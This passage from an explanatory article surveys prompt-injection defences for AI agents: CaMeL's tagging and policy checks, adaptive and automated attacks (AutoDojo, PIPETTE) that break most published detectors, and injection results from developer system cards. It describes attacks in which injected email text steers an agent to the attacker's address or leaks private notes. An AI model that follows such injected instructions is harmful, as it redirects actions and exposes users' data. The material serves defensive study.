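3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address, and tags it as untrusted because it came from the email.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the user's settings already list the address as trusted, it sends the message. Otherwise, it asks the user to approve the recipient.

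Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The quarantined model might follow it, but it has no tools and can only return an address. The program has no step for forwarding the inbox, and the email can't add one. The attacker could still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design would have sent the reminder to that address, whereas CaMeL's policy check makes the interpreter stop and request confirmation.

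*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a mathematical model of agents in which this kind of protection can be stated exactly: changing data labelled as untrusted cannot change any value that tests as trusted. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quarantined model recognising an attack, so rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker.

Tags can also protect private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that reads Alice's private notes and a stranger's email, asks the quarantined model to draft a reply, and sends it to the stranger. Without tags, an injection can get the model to quote the notes in the reply, even though the program runs as planned. With tags, the reply counts as private because one of its sources was private, so a policy can block it. But the policy would also block a reply that used nothing from the notes, because the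 tag depends only on what the model read.

### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL restricts what the agent does, but an injection can still make the quarantined model write a false summary or give the wrong meeting time. The user will see this answer if the program's last step displays it.

*SoK* (2026) notes that CaMeL's guarantee also assumes a trustworthy user request and correctly written policies, and that data may still leak through side channels or through a series of transfers that the policies allow individually. A program's choices can leak information too. If a program sends one of two harmless messages depending on whether a private file mentions an illness, the recipient can tell from the message whether it does, even though neither message contains anything from the file. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that tags which follow data but not the program's choices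 are not always enough.

Connecting several agents creates another weakness. If one agent passes text from a web page to a second agent as a request, the second agent's privileged model may treat that text as coming from a trusted user. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the interpreter so that tags stay attached to data passed between agents, and untrusted text cannot enter the second agent's instructions.

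CaMeL checks its policies at each tool call as the program runs. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security team that must approve any decision to cut a computer off from the network. If the program leaves out the approval step, CaMeL may detect this only at the end of a long investigation. CaMeLoT checks the whole program before it starts and, if a rule fails, has the privileged model repair the program. It can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every ticket it opens. It can reject safe programs because the check covers some paths that the program would never take.

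Somebody has to write and maintain these policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about leaving this to ordinary users.

Studies differ on how much defences reduce usefulness. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in Ma et al.'s tests, but on four of the five models it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence did. He et al. found a smaller effect, with a fall from 61.9% to 57.7% on Qwen3-4B and a slight rise on Llama 3.1 8B. These models completed few tasks to begin with, so there was less room for a defence to lower their performance.

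A program written in advance works well when the steps are clear from the request. It works much less well when the request is to deal with whatever is on a to-do list, because the agent has to read the list before it can know the steps.

Other system designs are less strict. Progent and DRIFT limit the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request, and ROPE checks that sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, come from the user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper that describes several more designs, all of which prevent an agent from solving "arbitrary tasks" to improve security.

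### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences in October 2025 with attacks adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but in the new tests the rates were above 90% for most of the 12. The table shows the share of test cases in which the adapted attacks succeeded. Two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks.

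| Defence | Kind | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | 96% to 98% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Detector with a secret test | Every case tested |
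| MELON | Detector with a second run | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The tests used different benchmarks, so the table doesn't show which defence is best, but it shows how little could be learned from the original tests. MetaSecAlign, for instance, had an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. None of the 12 defences was a system design like CaMeL.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected group, while an automated search broke 69% of them. The comparison somewhat favours people because it pools many people's efforts.

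The researchers assumed plenty of computing power, and in some tests the attacker could see a detector's confidence score or knew exactly how the defence worked. Few real attackers have these resources. The researchers reply that they were testing whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know a system's design. A defence can legitimately rely on attacks needing too much computation, as encryption does, but only if the amount needed is beyond current technology. By this standard, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours isn't secure.

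This is a good reply to anyone who presents such a defence as a solution. It is less useful to a company estimating its risk. The company needs to know how well a cheap attack works, since raising the cost of an attack from a few cents to several thousand dollars would put off many criminals.

### A cheaper attacker

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo partly because many attacks in the earlier study were created with human help, which made the attacks hard to reproduce. AutoDojo automates the process with a commercial language model, which receives a list of earlier injections and their success rates, suggests why some failed, and writes a new one. The model has six rounds for each target. It has no information about the defence or the user's request, and each injection has to work for several requests.

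The researchers tested ten defences on five models. The table shows the share of AgentDojo cases in which attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly small OpenAI model.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detector | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Detector | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Detector | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | System design | 2.6% | 6.4% |

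Without any defence, AutoDojo succeeded in 52.4% of cases, so even PIGuard roughly halved its success rate. The detectors therefore look more useful than in the study by Nasr and colleagues, who still expect detectors to stop some unsophisticated attacks. On the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo raised the rate against PIGuard only from zero to 4.6%.

The choice of model can also make a defence look better than it is. The fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have seemed almost perfect.

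Attacks succeeded more often when the user left more for the agent to decide. Some requests specified everything, such as a change to a particular new address. Others named the action but left details, such as the amount of a bill, in a file. A third kind left the action itself to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request was fully specified and 54.2% when outside content decided the action. When outside content decides the action, an injection can look like ordinary data, so a detector has little to find.

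System designs resisted repeated attacks much better. Against Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time for every kind of request on the three models in the main comparison. But on open-ended requests, Progent and DRIFT often achieved this by allowing only tools that read information, which can also stop the agent from doing what the user wanted. DRIFT reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent and ROPE lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points, which is a better trade-off for many users.

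### Why more attack data can make a worse defence

Automated attackers can supply thousands of examples for training a model to resist injections. But He and colleagues found that a program that finds more successful attacks doesn't always produce a better-defended model.

Researchers ran two existing attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection of attacks, and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The most effective of the three hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of test tasks and the other copy in 27.5%.

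With only 40 test tasks, these rates amount to 19 hijacked tasks against 11. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The rates therefore apply to tasks known to be vulnerable, not to typical tasks. The larger collection also gave the worse result in two of three further comparisons, but only by one or two tasks, so the evidence that a larger collection of attacks can produce a worse defence comes mainly from the first comparison.

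He and colleagues think the cause is that automated attackers tend to repeat whatever has worked. Both programs had features meant to encourage variety, but these features measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one technique may learn to resist that technique and little else.

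To test this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe how each attack worked and grouped the descriptions into recurring techniques. Another model then rated how well those techniques explained a separate set of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score on Qwen3-4B levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early in training. The scores fit the explanation, but nobody has checked the ratings against human judgement.

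PIPETTE gives its attack program an extra reward for successful attacks that use a new technique. On Qwen3-4B, its score reached about 0.60, and ordinary reinforcement learning on its collection of 8,299 attacks reduced the worst-case hijacking rate to 20.0%. The collection was larger than either of the others, so a large number of attacks does no harm if they are varied enough. However, the improvement may come partly from the extra examples.

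The full method also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. Two automated searches then attacked the trained models, making up to about 250 attempts on each of the 40 tasks. The table shows the share of tasks hijacked by the more successful search.

| Model | Original | After PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
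| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

Across both searches, the rates after training ranged from 0% to 10%. The models also remained useful. Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 93.8% before training. Under attack, though, it completed the user's task less often than the original model did.

These are good results, but a stronger attacker might well do better. The searches used a model with only 4 billion weights to write the attacks, and nobody adapted them to PIPETTE. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked just as good until somebody adapted attacks to them.

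### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish some prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The attack success rates are hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the safeguards in use. VentureBeat summarised the results that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| What the agent did | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
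|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on code in a restricted environment | 200 | No | 0% |
| Operated a computer through its screen | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Operated a computer through its screen | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Operated a computer through its screen | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

Someone could truthfully report an attack success rate of either 0% or 78.6% for the same model. Eleven successes in 14 scenarios would give the higher figure, so the test may have been quite small.

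Anthropic's later models seem to resist prompt injection better. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises the system card for Claude Fable 5, adaptive attacks on coding tasks had a success rate of 0.41% against that model in June, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, and not the share of scenarios, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

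Anthropic also reported in June that Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, had the best result yet on an outside injection benchmark from Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect injections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test included, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

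The rates already given for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (just under 4% of GPT-Red's attempts) and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash (21.8% of scenarios, with ten attempts at each) come from different tests, so they don't show whether one company's models are safer than the other's.

### Does automation favour the attacker or the defender?

A defender has to stop every attack that matters, because an attacker needs only one success. But a developer can test a model before release and repeat the tests after every change. Google runs adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini. Google and OpenAI are among the developers that train their models on the attacks they find, according to He and colleagues.

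A simple model shows when this should be enough. Suppose a system has *W* separate weaknesses, and the developer and the attackers search for them with the same methods, but the developer makes *r* times as many attempts. The developer finds any given weakness first with probability *r*/(*r* + 1). If the searches are independent and the developer fixes each weakness immediately, the chance of finding all of them first is

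(*r*/(*r* + 1))<sup>*W*</sup>.

If a developer makes 99 times as many attempts as attackers do, it has about a 90% chance of finding every weakness first when there are ten, but only about a 37% chance when there are 100. A large testing budget therefore helps most when a system has few weaknesses, which is a reason to limit what the agent can do as well as to train the model. The calculation may also overstate the benefit of testing, because attackers may use different methods from the developer.

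Testing also becomes less informative as a model improves. He et al. ran their attack program only once, against the original model. They suspect that a second round against the trained model might produce too few successes for the program to learn from. A different program might still find weaknesses, as Yin et al.'s attacker did where two other methods had failed.

The developer also has to fix a weakness quickly. Microsoft took from January to May 2025 to finish its patch for EchoLeak, whereas an attacker exploited a flaw in Cline's agent eight days after it was published. Changing a detector or withdrawing a tool is usually faster than retraining a model, so these cruder measures are useful until a better fix is ready. A company that runs its model as an online service can protect every customer at once, but people who have downloaded a model have to install the new version themselves.

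Limiting the number of attempts can be very effective. In the computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6, the attack success rate was 17.8% with one attempt and no extra safeguards, but 57.1% with 200 attempts and the safeguards on. A limit is hard to enforce, however, because hostile emails can come from many addresses and an attacker can practise on another copy of the system. AutoDojo's attacker also needed only six rounds, although each round tried the injection on several requests.

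Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions, such as payments and deletions, stops software from completing an attack alone. It can also alert the user to an attempted attack, because a request to pay a stranger may look suspicious. Approval works badly if the agent asks too often. The CaMeL paper, which Willison quotes, warns of "user fatigue", where people who see constant requests start to approve everything. Willison adds that fatigue can affect experts too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

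How well approval works also depends on what the person can see. In the attack that stole a login key, Cursor asked for permission, but its window did not show the key. A better request would show the recipient, the data and where each came from, and CaMeL's tags record much of this. Asking early also helps, because before work starts the user has less reason to approve a plan without checking it. With Nikolaou and colleagues' method, an agent can discover at that stage that its plan needs approval.

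Automation probably favours the defender when one company builds the model, tests it constantly and restricts what its agents can do. The position is worse for a small business that connects a downloaded model to its email and adds a free detector. It benefits little from the large developers' private testing, while an attacker can practise on the same model and detector in private.
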